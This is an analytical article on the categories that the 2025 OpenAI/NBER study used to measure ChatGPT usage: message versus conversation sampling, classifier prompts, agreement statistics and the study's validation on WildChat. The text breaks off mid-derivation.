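# How People Use ChatGPT: the OpenAI and NBER Usage Categories and Their Limits as a Labelling Scheme

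## Messages, conversations and labels

By July 2025, some 700 million people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, each week and sending it about 18 billion messages. Outsiders could say little about what the messages were for, because the chats are private. In September 2025, seven researchers from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They took a random sample of messages from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and used a language model to sort each one into one of 24 topics. The topics are combined into a few broad topic groups. Three of these groups, Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing, made up nearly 80% of messages over that period.

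A message, in this sense, is one turn that the user types. Many people who quote the figures are thinking of conversations instead. A conversation is a whole ChatGPT thread, however many subjects it covers. Chatterji and colleagues write in their own abstract that the three groups account for nearly 80% "of all conversations", although they labelled messages. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, and the Harvard Gazette (2025) gives it as nearly 1 million messages.

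The slip is harmless if labels made for messages also describe conversations. The central question about these categories is whether they do, because other researchers have since applied them to whole conversations.

### From chat logs to percentages

Turning chat logs into a statement like "Writing is 28% of use" takes four steps. Researchers choose a unit to count, write a list of categories, have a person or a classifier assign the categories to the units, and count the results. Recent work usually uses a classifier, which here is a language model given a prompt with definitions of the categories and instructions to choose among them. Chatterji and colleagues chose a model partly for privacy, since it let them label messages without any human seeing them.

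Whether usage is counted by message, conversation or person can change the result more than any error by the model. Suppose one person asks nine factual questions, each in a new conversation, and another sends eleven messages about the wording of a job application in a single conversation. Writing is then correctly measured as 55% of messages (11 of 20), 10% of conversations (1 of 10) and the main use of 50% of people (1 of 2).

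Software determines where each message and thread ends, but not where the subject changes within a thread. Readers can disagree about where it changes even when they agree on which subjects are present. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) treats dividing continuous text as a separate source of error, with its own measure of agreement. Counting messages avoids this problem, but a message such as "Make it shorter" has no topic by itself. The 2025 study therefore shows the classifier some of the preceding messages along with each message it labels.

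### WildChat

Companies rarely let outsiders into their logs, so much public research relies on conversations contributed by volunteers. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest such collections. The team put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and let anyone use them after consenting, over two screens, to publication of the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The service stored each turn separately, so the team had to reconstruct the conversations by matching the earlier text, IP addresses and browser details.

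About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one message, and 3.7% have more than ten. The average is roughly 2.5 messages. Single-message conversations, 59% of the total, therefore hold only about 23% of the messages. The other 77% are in longer conversations, where the subject can change.

Zhao and colleagues report that users often change topics within a conversation, though they base this on a qualitative reading and give no rate. One user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message asked for PHP code for a web page that divides up a shared bill. Another went from the meaning of a Chinese phrase to the equation of a circle. Zhao and colleagues' table of uses doesn't capture these changes because it covers only the first turn of English conversations, from a subsample of 1,000, so the PHP request would not have been counted as coding. By that count, 61.9%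 were "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% were analysis or explanation of decisions, and 6.7% were coding.

WildChat's users came through chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where programmers host demonstrations, so they are not a sample of ChatGPT's users. Zhao and colleagues warn that people from the IT world probably dominate and that this could raise the number of coding questions. Coding's 6.7% share suggests that any increase was small, at least in first messages. They also expect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to type things they would not type on a site with registration. Writing's share in their table is more than double its 28.1% share of messages in the 2025 study's sample, but the users, the list of categories and the unit all differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

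A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and needs more care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses it to follow chatbot use over time, drops 3,099 addresses that account for 677,000 conversations and keeps about 2.5 million conversations. It also reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period. A few thousand heavy senders can evidently cause large changes in percentages based on conversation counts.

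### One label or several, from a list or from the data

The thread about depression and PHP also shows why it matters how many labels an item may have. A single-label scheme gives each item exactly one category, while a multi-label scheme gives it as many as apply. If the items are messages, a single label loses little information here, because the thread yields one personal question and one request for code. If the item is the whole conversation, a single-label scheme needs a rule for choosing between them. It could use the first message, the subject with the most messages, or a judgement of the main purpose, and reasonable people could pick different rules. A multi-label scheme keeps both subjects, but its percentages then add up to more than 100, and a message that mentions code in passing may count as much as an hour of debugging.

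Categories can be fixed in advance or discovered from the data. The 2025 study used a usage taxonomy, a fixed list that has to cover every use. The alternative is to have a program group similar texts and to name the groups afterwards, as Anthropic's Clio system does with conversations from its chatbot Claude. *WildVis* (2024), an interactive viewer for large chat collections, shows a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, on its map of WildChat. Its map of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million conversations, has a cluster about chemistry. A fixed list would most likely have scattered the Midjourney requests over broader categories such as writing or images, and nobody would have noticed how many there were. But discovered groups depend on the data, so comparing June with July, which a fixed list allows directly, first requires establishing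 that the groups from the two months are the same.

### Measuring agreement

Whatever the scheme, someone has to check the labels. The usual check is to have people label a sample by hand and compare. Suppose a human reader and a classifier go through the same 100 messages and mark each one as Writing or Other, with this result:

| | Classifier: Writing | Classifier: Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
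| Reader: Writing | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader: Other | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages. But two labellers who paid no attention to the text would also agree quite often, simply because most messages are Other. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller chose labels at random in their own proportions. Both would choose Writing with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both would choose Other with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so $p_e$ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With 24 categories the formula is the same, and $p_e$ sums over all 24.

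An agreement score of 0.625 counts as "substantial" on the scale of Landis and Koch but "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study of how consistently people classify blood-flow traces, uses both scales side by side. These terms are conventions, so it is better to quote the number.

When a category is rare, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. If 2 messages in 100 are about loneliness and a classifier never uses that label, it agrees with the reader 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a similar result from real data. Eight raters filled in a hospital checklist from 20 record extracts, and on one item they agreed 97% of the time with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027 (Fleiss' kappa is a relative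 of Cohen's for more than two raters). High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can find a rare use, and a low kappa on a rare use may come from a handful of items.

Unlike kappa, which is symmetric between the two labellers, precision and recall are measured against one of them, normally the human, whose labels are taken as correct. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct. Of the 25 messages the classifier marked as Writing, 20 were Writing, so its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of items deserving a label that receive it. The classifier found 20 of the 30 Writing messages, so its recall is 67%. The measured share equals the true share times recall divided by precision, in this case 30% × 0.667 / 0.80 = 25%. If the classifier had wrongly added ten messages instead of five, its measured share would have been exactly right at 30%, even though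 a third of its Writing labels would have been wrong. Shares can therefore be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, which is somewhat reassuring for population statistics but not for anyone who wants to use the label on a particular chat.

In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic detectors of toxic language over the users' turns. One flagged 8.12% of turns, the other flagged 6.05%, and both flagged the same 3.73%. Raw agreement was about 93%, but kappa was only about 0.49. When the team read turns that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so each detector had decent precision but missed many toxic turns. Together they flagged 10.46% of turns, so if every flag was right, recall was at most 78% for the first detector and 58% for the second.

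### What was known before September 2025

Most earlier figures on chatbot use came from surveys. Surveys can cover age, job or motive, which logs seldom record, but Chatterji and colleagues point out that there is reason to expect bias when people report their own use, and that none of the surveys could directly track how much people chatted or about what. Handa and colleagues had already published statistics from Anthropic's Claude logs in 2025, as had Tomlinson and colleagues from Microsoft's Copilot logs. The other sources were the public collections, which have the skews already described.

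The most widely repeated result came from a separate study by Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs the consultancy Filtered. He read what people wrote about generative AI on public forums, mainly Reddit, sorted it into more than a hundred use cases and ranked them. The *2025 Top-100 Gen AI Use Case Report* (Zao-Sanders, 2025) put "Therapy / companionship" first, with "Organize my life" and "Find purpose" among the new entries. The writer Doug Belshaw was unconvinced, noting in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the ranking had come without a methodology and that Reddit skews young and male.

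The 2025 study seemed to contradict the ranking, since its nearest topic, Relationships and Personal Reflection, made up only 1.9% of messages in the May 2024 to June 2025 sample. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, replied that the gap is smaller than it looks, because his top use case made up only about 4% of his data. He attributes the remaining two percentage points to method. He is right that the rank exaggerated the difference, since 4% can be enough to come first in a list of more than a hundred entries. Still, his figure is about twice the study's, and it is a share of forum posts rather than messages. People post about the uses they think are worth writing about. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a divorce may well post about it, but hardly anyone posts about asking for a recipe. Zao-Sanders counts this as a strength of the method because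 it picks up how strongly people feel about a use, but it cannot also show how common that use is.

Results from different companies' logs also differ. In Zao-Sanders's comparison, coding made up 36% of Anthropic's sample, 8% of his own and 4.2% of OpenAI's. He suggests this is partly because Anthropic's category is a little wider, since it includes mathematics, and partly because Claude had an early reputation among programmers. He thinks some of the difference still needs explaining.

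## How the 2025 study built its topic categories

Some of the gap between OpenAI's 4.2% for programming and Anthropic's 36% may come from whose messages OpenAI counted, how it sampled them, and what the researchers told a language model to label as programming. Chatterji and colleagues print most of their prompts in an appendix. OpenAI published other details later, when it turned the categories into a regularly updated statistic, Signals, and documented its methods.

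### Authors and access

In spring 2025 David Deming, a Harvard economist who studies AI adoption and the labour market, presented his research at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the Harvard Gazette, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, proposed a joint study using the company's internal data.

The title page of *How People Use ChatGPT* lists OpenAI as an affiliation for six of the seven authors, all but Deming. Chatterji is also a professor at Duke, and Zoe Hitzig and Christopher Ong also have Harvard posts. Thomas Cunningham, Carl Yan Shan and Kevin Wadman list only OpenAI, though Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute now lists Cunningham at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Harvard's ethics board approved the work, and the authors offer their code on request. OpenAI keeps the messages, so outsiders can run the same prompts on other chats but cannot repeat the count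 on the original messages.

OpenAI had a stake in how the results looked. Its announcement cites the spread of ChatGPT beyond early users to support its belief that access to AI should be a basic right. That interest seems unlikely to distort the share of messages asking for translations. It could matter more for sensitive choices, such as what counts as companionship, but the wording of the categories is public, so anyone can inspect those choices.

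### Drawing the sample

The study covers ChatGPT's consumer plans, which at the time were Free, Plus and Pro, but not its Business, Enterprise and Education plans. Contracts that a lawyer drafts with ChatGPT are therefore included only if the lawyer uses a personal account rather than an employer's. OpenAI still publishes shares for the same topic groups, and warns in *Signals individual data* that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding product, probably understates business and technical uses. The study's 4.2% share for programming is probably also too low because it excludes enterprise accounts.

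*What ChatGPT Users Want* adds that the messages came from logged-in adults. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists more exclusions for Signals: people who opted out of having their messages used to train models, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. If the 2025 sample had the same gaps, it could undercount personal reflection, because people who delete a chat or opt out of training may well be those with something private to discuss. Leaving out minors also removes a lot of homework. Nobody has published the size of either effect.

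Chatterji and colleagues took a uniform random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, then picked one message at random from each. OpenAI describes this method when it contrasts the study with Signals, which samples uniformly over messages, and notes that the change in method shifted some of the shares.

The difference is easy to miss and it affects what the percentages mean. Let conversation $i$ contain $n_i$ user messages, of which $m_i$ are about, say, writing, and let there be $C$ conversations. A uniform draw over messages estimates $S_{\text{msg}}$, while one message from each conversation estimates $S_{\text{conv}}$:

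$$S_{\text{msg}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{conv}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

$S_{\text{conv}}$ weights every conversation equally, regardless of length. In the earlier example of nine factual questions and one long thread about a job application, writing's share is 10% by $S_{\text{conv}}$ and 55% by $S_{\text{msg}}$.

When a study labels one message per conversation, a topic's share of the labels matches its share of all messages if the topic is equally common in short and long conversations, and diverges to the extent that it is not. In WildChat, single-message conversations hold about 23% of the messages but would supply 59% of the labels under this method. If quick factual questions tend to stand alone, the 2025 study gives them more weight than they have in the total traffic. If programming sessions tend to run long, the study's 4.2% figure for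 programming is too low as a share of all messages.

A simple correction, in principle, would be to weight each sampled message by the length of the conversation it came from. OpenAI attributes differences between the study's shares and those in Signals to the sampling, which implies that the 2025 figures were not corrected this way. OpenAI's data dictionary for Signals does describe weights, but they make each day's share of the sample match that day's share of the month's messages. These weights never exceed 1.5, and OpenAI calls their effect minor.

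The design also helps explain the conflicting sample sizes in press reports. The study took one message per conversation, so its 1.1 million conversations yielded about 1.1 million labelled messages and cannot have supplied the 1.58 million that *What ChatGPT Users Want* attributes to them. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* gives more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users, and an end date of July 2025 instead of June. These figures evidently describe a separate sample, built around users, which the team needed to relate messages to people's occupations and education. OpenAI's own figure of "1.5 million conversations" appears to be the same number, with messages mislabelled as conversations.

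### From message to label

OpenAI describes the classification process for Signals, which uses the study's classifiers. First, an internal language-model tool strips personal details from the text, and the pipeline separates the message from the user's account. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then assigns the topic. It receives at most the ten preceding messages as context, and each message is truncated to 5,000 characters.

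The ten-message limit on context was a compromise. The team didn't label whole conversations because many people keep a single thread going indefinitely and switch subjects within it. The limit is enough to include a cover letter when the user writes "Make it shorter" a few turns later, but not when the user pasted the letter twenty messages earlier and has been discussing salaries since.

OpenAI says it set the 5,000-character limit because very long inputs introduce variability. The limit is roughly 800 words of English, enough for nearly any question but not for a pasted report or a long piece of code. People often paste the document first and type the request underneath. If the cut removes the end of such a message, the model receives most of the report without the request, and its label is a guess about whether the user wanted a translation, a critique or a summary.

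The full prompt is in *openai-classifier-prompts* (cipherself, 2025), which a GitHub user copied from the paper's appendix, and in OpenAI's data dictionary. It gives each of the 24 topics a name, a one-line definition and usually about five sample messages, some in French, Spanish or another language. The model must reply with only the name of one topic. If a conversation involves several topics, the model must choose the one most relevant to the last message. The prompt states this rule twice, with "LAST" in capitals both times.

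The model returned only a category name for each message, so the labels don't show which classifications were uncertain. When a message fell between two topics, the model picked one, and the statistics count that choice the same way as a clear case, such as a request to draw an astronaut. Asking for a second choice or a confidence score would have let readers see how much of each category is borderline. The team did compare its labels with human readers' labels on WildChat conversations, and it used separate prompts to mark each message as work or non-work and as Asking, Doing or Expressing.

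### The 24 topics

Chatterji and colleagues adapted their topic categories from a classifier that OpenAI's internal research teams already used. Some of the prompt's wording suggests that the classifier was built for conversations rather than messages. The prompt ends with a reference back to "the user conversation at the top" and a question about what capability the user is seeking.

The prompt uses the term "capability" for what the paper calls a topic, and it fits the list better because only some of the categories are subjects. Cooking is a subject, but translation is a task the software can do on any subject, creating an image is a type of output, and role play is a way of interacting. Each message gets only one label, so a request for a Spanish version of a leaflet about diabetes is labelled Translation and isn't counted under health. The study's health share is therefore a minimum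 for the share of messages that concern health, and the same is true of any other subject that people also write, translate or program about.

The table lists all 24 topics with their shares of the May 2024 to June 2025 sample. The examples paraphrase sample messages from the prompt, except in the last row, which has none. Small differences between a group and the sum of its topics come from rounding.

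| Topic group | Topic | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practical Guidance, 28.3%** | Tutoring or Teaching | 10.2% | How black holes work |
| | How-To Advice | 8.5% | Cleaning a hardwood floor |
| | Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care | 5.7% | A routine for oily skin |
| | Creative Ideation | 3.9% | Names for a coffee shop |
| **Writing, 28.1%** | Edit or Critique Provided Text | 10.6% | Proofreading an article |
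| | Personal Writing or Communication | 8.0% | An apology to one's boss |
| | Translation | 4.5% | "Good morning" in Japanese |
| | Argument or Summary Generation | 3.6% | A summary of relativity theory |
| | Write Fiction | 1.4% | A sonnet about time |
| **Seeking Information, 21.3%** | Specific Info | 18.3% | Current conflicts in the Middle East |
| | Purchasable Products | 2.1% | The price of Nike shoes |
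| | Cooking and Recipes | 0.9% | A lasagna recipe |
| **Technical Help, 7.5%** | Computer Programming | 4.2% | A JavaScript error |
| | Mathematical Calculation | 3.0% | Kilometres into miles |
| | Data Analysis | 0.4% | A regression on supplied data |
| **Multimedia, 6.0%** | Create an Image | 4.2% | A futuristic city |
| | Generate or Retrieve Other Media | 1.1% | Slides for a tax-law conference |
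| | Analyze an Image | 0.6% | The text of a sign in a photo |
| **Self-Expression, 4.3%** | Greetings and Chitchat | 2.0% | "Hola" |
| | Relationships and Personal Reflection | 1.9% | A quarrel with one's wife |
| | Games and Role Play | 0.4% | A dungeon master's story |
| **Other/Unknown, 4.6%** | Asking About the Model | 0.4% | Who made the chatbot |
| | Other; Unclear | 4.1% together | |

The model chooses among the 24 category names without being shown the broader groups. The researchers then add up the results by group, using a fixed mapping that OpenAI gives in a footnote to its data dictionary. A dispute about a group can therefore concern either the mapping or how the model sorted individual messages. Anyone can regroup the categories using the shares above, but outsiders cannot redo the sorting.

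### Where the boundaries run

Some requests are easy to categorise, such as those to draw something or translate a sentence into German. Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, two of the three largest categories, are much harder to tell apart.

The researchers distinguish guidance from Seeking Information by whether the answer is customised. A fact is the same for everyone who asks, and Search Engine Journal quotes their remark that Seeking Information "appears to be a very close substitute for web search". Guidance is interactive, since ChatGPT can fit a study plan or a workout to one person and change it when that person objects. This distinction seems right for typical cases.

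 The prompt, however, contains no such rule. The model works from one-line definitions and sample messages, and several of the samples cut across the distinction:

- Asking how black holes work is Tutoring or Teaching, and so Practical Guidance. Asking what regenerative agriculture is counts as Specific Info, and so Seeking Information. Neither answer depends on who is asking.
- Asking for a good laptop under $1,000 is Purchasable Products, and so Seeking Information, although the answer has to fit a budget.
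- A step-by-step guide to making sushi is Cooking and Recipes, and so Seeking Information. Advice on replacing a flat tire is How-To Advice, and so Practical Guidance.

The cooking rule matters little, because moving all recipes into Practical Guidance would shift only 0.9 points. The tutoring rule matters more. If the researchers had mapped the whole topic to Seeking Information, that group would have come first with 31.5%, and Practical Guidance would have fallen to 18.1%. The two groups are 7 points apart, so moving 3.5 points, about a third of the tutoring messages, would make them tie. Another careful reader could plausibly take a third of those messages for plain requests for facts. A pupil revising for an exam and an adult who has just watched a documentary can type the same question about the French Revolution, and unless earlier messages reveal the purpose, the model has no basis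 for classifying them differently.

Tutoring also overlaps with other categories. In the sample messages, a request to explain derivatives and integrals counts as tutoring, but a request for the integral of sin(x) counts as Mathematical Calculation. A request to explain inheritance in Java counts as Computer Programming, though it is just as much a request for a lesson. A request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln counts as Writing, though a student may want it for the same reason as an explanation. The 10.2% for Tutoring or Teaching therefore covers requests for explanations, mostly outside programming. It does not measure how much students use ChatGPT, and it includes requests from people who are not studying anything.

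The Writing category is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. The paper's definition, as reproduced by National Review, covers producing emails and documents, as well as editing, critiquing, summarising and translating text that the user provides. Without Translation, the group's share would be 23.6%. Asking how to say "happy birthday" in Hindi counts as Writing, but a learner's confusion about the two Spanish verbs for "to be" counts as tutoring.

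According to the same passage, users ask ChatGPT to modify their own text in about two-thirds of Writing messages. Editing and Translation make up only 15.1 of the group's 28.1 points, or 54%. Adding Argument or Summary Generation brings the total to 18.7 points, or 67%, so the two-thirds figure seems to include that topic. But the prompt defines the topic as arguments and summaries on subjects the user has not provided in detail, and its samples include requests for new text, such as an essay on Lincoln and a summary of the Book of Matthew. A request for the main points of a pasted report doesn't fit this definition, and it doesn't quite fit the one for editing, which covers improving or modifying text. It is therefore safer to say that users ask for changes to their own text in more than half of Writing messages.

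The Technical Help group covers programming, data analysis and mathematics, including arithmetic such as dividing 400,000 by 23. It excludes ordinary technical support, so getting onto the wifi and turning off a screensaver are both How-To Advice. Spreadsheet requests are split between groups. Working out how much someone spent from a spreadsheet of expenses is Data Analysis, but creating a spreadsheet for mortgage payments is Multimedia, along with slides and podcasts. Technical Help's 7.5% share therefore includes simple arithmetic and leaves out many questions that would normally be called technical.

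Relationships and Personal Reflection, the topic behind the widely quoted 1.9%, also needs to be read with care, because it leaves out some of what people mean by companionship. A user who writes "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" gets the label Games and Role Play. Someone who tells the chatbot about a wonderful day and asks how its own day went gets Greetings and Chitchat, and requests for tips on reducing stress fall under self-care. All of Self-Expression comes to 4.3%, close to the roughly 4% that Zao-Sanders found for therapy and companionship in forum posts, but that total also includes word games and every bare "hello", so the match doesn't confirm his figure. Companionship was evidently a small part of use by either measure, though its exact share depends on which of these messages one counts.

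### The results to mid-2025

Over the whole sample, Practical Guidance led Writing by 0.2 percentage points. Any of the boundary decisions above could shift the shares by far more than that, so it makes more sense to call the two categories level. The averages also don't show a large change during the period. Search Engine Journal reports how the three main groups changed over the year to mid-2025, and TechSpot gives 28.8% for Practical Guidance, apparently the value for June 2025. The Technical Help values come from the same study.

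| Topic group | Mid-2024 | Average, May 2024 to June 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | about 29% | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Writing | 36% | 28.1% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 21.3% | 24% |
| Technical Help | nearly 12% | 7.5% | about 5% |

The combined share of the three largest groups fell only from 79% to 77%, so the headline figure of "nearly 80%" barely changed, even though Writing lost twelve percentage points and Seeking Information gained ten. By mid-2025 Writing no longer shared the lead. Its share was 28% across the whole sample and 24% at the end, so either figure is correct if the period is stated.

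The number of Writing messages grew even as their share fell. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages grew about 3.4-fold and non-work messages about eightfold. Work messages started at 47% of the total and non-work messages at 53%, so total messages grew nearly sixfold. Writing kept about two-thirds of its old share, which means the number of Writing messages roughly quadrupled. By the same rough arithmetic, Technical Help messages more than doubled. Both shares fell because other uses grew faster. Multimedia's share also rose, after OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT.

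The topics rank differently in work-related messages. Writing made up about 40% of these messages in June 2025, compared with 24% of all messages, and Technical Help made up about 10%, compared with 5%. Seeking Information was more common in personal use. These figures cover only consumer accounts, and they depend on the model's inference about whether each message was for work, made without information about the user's job.

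### Messages and conversations in the abstract

Chatterji and colleagues switch between messages and conversations several times in their short abstract, and journalists followed them. TechSpot presents its 28.8% as a share of the sampled conversations, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, which carries a Washington Post report, gives 28.3% "of all chats". The two outlets give different periods, but both report a share of conversations when it should be a share of messages.

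The wording is less wrong than it looks because the team sampled conversations first, which gives each conversation equal weight, as in a count of conversations. The team then labelled one randomly chosen message from each. A thread with six messages about a cover letter and four factual questions about the employer therefore has a 60% chance of being counted as Writing and a 40% chance of being counted as Seeking Information. Over a million threads those chances average out, so 28.1% is a good estimate of the average share of a conversation's messages that are Writing. It does not give the share of conversations that are mainly about writing, or the share that contain any writing. The share that contain any writing must be at least 28.1%, since a thread with a single request for an edit would count in full. The share that are mainly about writing could be higher or lower, depending on how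 people mix subjects.

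## Intent labels, work labels and the check against human readers

Chatterji and colleagues ran five classifiers over the sampled messages. One labelled the topic, another labelled the user's intent (what they wanted from the chatbot), and a third labelled whether the message was for work. A fourth matched messages to work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and a fifth rated how satisfied the user seemed with the answer. Much of the paper's economic argument depends on the intent and work labels.

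### Asking, Doing and Expressing

The intent prompt, which cipherself copied along with the topic prompt, has three labels. Asking means seeking information or advice that informs the user or helps with a decision. Its samples include "What was the inflation rate last year?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan. Doing means requesting output that the model mostly creates, such as a more formal version of an email or a table of project milestones. Expressing covers messages that do neither. The prompt has no sample for it, but "I'm feeling worried", a sample from the topic prompt, would fit.

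The distinction follows two ways economists model office work. In task-based models, a job is a set of outputs, so software that writes a report does part of the job. In problem-solving models, a worker's value lies in making good decisions, and advice can raise that value. The paper, in a long extract reproduced by Belshaw, links Doing to task-based models and Asking to problem-solving models. It also cites a model by the economists Ide and Talamas in which AI is either a co-worker that produces output or a co-pilot that gives advice.

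Over the whole sample, from May 2024 to June 2025, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing. Asking and Doing were about level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had reached 52% and Doing had declined.

Chatterji and colleagues take this as evidence that ChatGPT probably raises workers' output through decision support. They add that Asking is more common among educated users in highly paid professions. But their figure for work-related messages fits this argument less well. In July 2025, about 56% of these messages were Doing, meaning that the user wanted something produced. Asking leads overall because of personal use.

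The extract also puts Writing at nearly three-quarters of the Doing messages at work. That would be about 41% of all work messages, but the whole Writing group makes up only roughly 40%, so practically every Writing message would have to be Doing. The team has also reported that about 35% of work messages are both Writing and Doing. That would make Writing 63% of Doing at work, which is easier to believe.

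Intent overlaps heavily with topic. About 90% of Seeking Information messages and 70% of Practical Guidance messages are Asking. About 80% of Multimedia messages are Doing, and Writing supplies more Doing messages than any other group. Technical Help splits about evenly between Asking and Doing, perhaps because programmers sometimes want code and sometimes want to know why their code fails. Multiplying these rates by each group's share of all messages suggests that Seeking Information and Practical Guidance account for about four-fifths of Asking messages.

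The change in topics may therefore explain part of the trend towards Asking, even if users approach each kind of task as they did before. Seeking Information gained ten percentage points in the year to mid-2025, which alone would add about nine points to Asking. The decline of Technical Help would subtract about three and a half.

The line between Asking and Doing is also hard to draw in individual cases. In tests on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the published prompt labelled a request to be told how to make an email look more professional as Asking, though the user presumably wanted a better email. A terse query about setting an environment variable while installing software with Helm, a tool for managing applications on servers, was labelled Doing, though it reads like a web search. The blog proposes four modes instead: assistant, advisor, companion and teacher. These would separate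 requests for explanations from requests for advice, but the email request could still fall under either assistant or advisor.

### Work or not work

The work prompt is a few lines long. The labelling model answers 1 if the user's last message seems likely to be "related to doing some work/employment" and 0 if not. The prompt gives one example of each answer, a request to rewrite an HR complaint for 1 and a question about whether ice reduces pimples for 0.

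Chatterji and colleagues describe the work label as showing whether a message is "used for paid work". The prompt doesn't contain the word "paid" or mention homework, volunteering or job hunting. A cover letter is related to employment, but the applicant isn't paid to write it. The model has to classify such cases without guidance from the prompt.

The classifier has to label messages as work or non-work without knowing the user's occupation or education. If a history teacher preparing a lesson asks what caused the French Revolution, nothing in the text shows that the question is for work, so it may be labelled non-work. The opposite error also occurs, for instance when a student's exercise reads like an office task, but it is probably less frequent because plain questions are so common.

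By this label, non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, rather than from newcomers with different habits.

Thoughtful Technologist suggests that the trend might reflect classification bias instead of behaviour. This can be tested with a little algebra. Let $w$ be the true share of work messages, $r$ the share of those that the model labels as work, and $f$ the share of non-work messages that it wrongly labels as work. The measured share is then

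$$w' = r\,w + f\,(1 - w)$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay the same, a change in $w$ produces a measured change only $(r - f)$ times as large, so constant errors make a trend look smaller than it is. With $r$ = 0.90 and $f$ = 0.05, for example, the measured fall in work messages from 47% to 27% corresponds to a true fall from about 49% to 26%. If the true share had not changed, the proportion of work messages that the model labels correctly would have to have dropped from 90% to about 50% within a year. Users may have started to write shorter messages with fewer clues, but a drop that large is hard to believe, so the direction of the trend is less doubtful than the level of the work share.

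### The validation on WildChat

The usual way to find $r$ and $f$ is to have people read some of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues ruled this out to protect users' privacy, and they write that "no one ever looked directly at the content of user messages". Instead, they compared human readers' labels with the model's on messages from WildChat, a collection whose users had agreed to publication. The results are in Appendix B of the paper.

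Thoughtful Technologist reports a sample size of 149 and a kappa between human readers of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality (the satisfaction rating). Other secondary accounts of the appendix put agreement on the work label at 0.66 between humans and 0.83 between the model and the humans, and the model's score on interaction quality at about 0.14.

The 0.46 for topic is easier to judge when converted to raw agreement, $p_o = \kappa + (1 - \kappa)\,p_e$, where $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance and depends on how common each category is. If the validation messages had the same mix as the ChatGPT sample, $p_e$ would be about 0.08 for the 24 topics and 0.22 for the seven groups. Two careful readers following the same definitions would then choose the same topic about 50% of the time if the 0.46 describes topics, or the same group about 58% of the time if it describes groups.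 With this much disagreement, a difference of two or three points between topic groups shouldn't carry much weight.

The precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of what it represents. The blog's main complaint about the check, that 149 items is tiny for labels on millions of messages, therefore rests on a misleading comparison. With 149 items, a kappa of 0.83 has a margin of roughly 0.09 either way, which is wide but still narrow enough to distinguish a good label from a poor one.

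The complaint is stronger for individual topics. Relationships and Personal Reflection makes up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, so it would be expected to come up about three times in 149 messages. At least eleven of the 24 topics would be expected to come up fewer than five times. The check therefore gives very little evidence about the precision or recall of the labels behind some of the most quoted figures, including the one for companionship. A better design would have sampled extra messages from the rare topics.

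The blog also argues against using one language model to label conversations with another, and favours a simpler classifier, whose errors are easier to trace. But a simpler classifier usually has to learn from thousands of labelled examples. Someone would have had to read and label thousands of private messages, or the team would have had to train the classifier on public chats and hope that it worked on private ones.

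### What human disagreement does to a model's score

The model scored 0.83 on the work label, higher than the humans' 0.66. This can happen because researchers usually compare a model with the majority label, in which individual readers' mistakes partly cancel out, but compare human readers with one another individually.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that each reader independently picks the right one with probability $q$. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and half of their agreement would arise by chance, so

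$$\kappa_{\text{human}} = 2\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] - 1 = (2q - 1)^2$$

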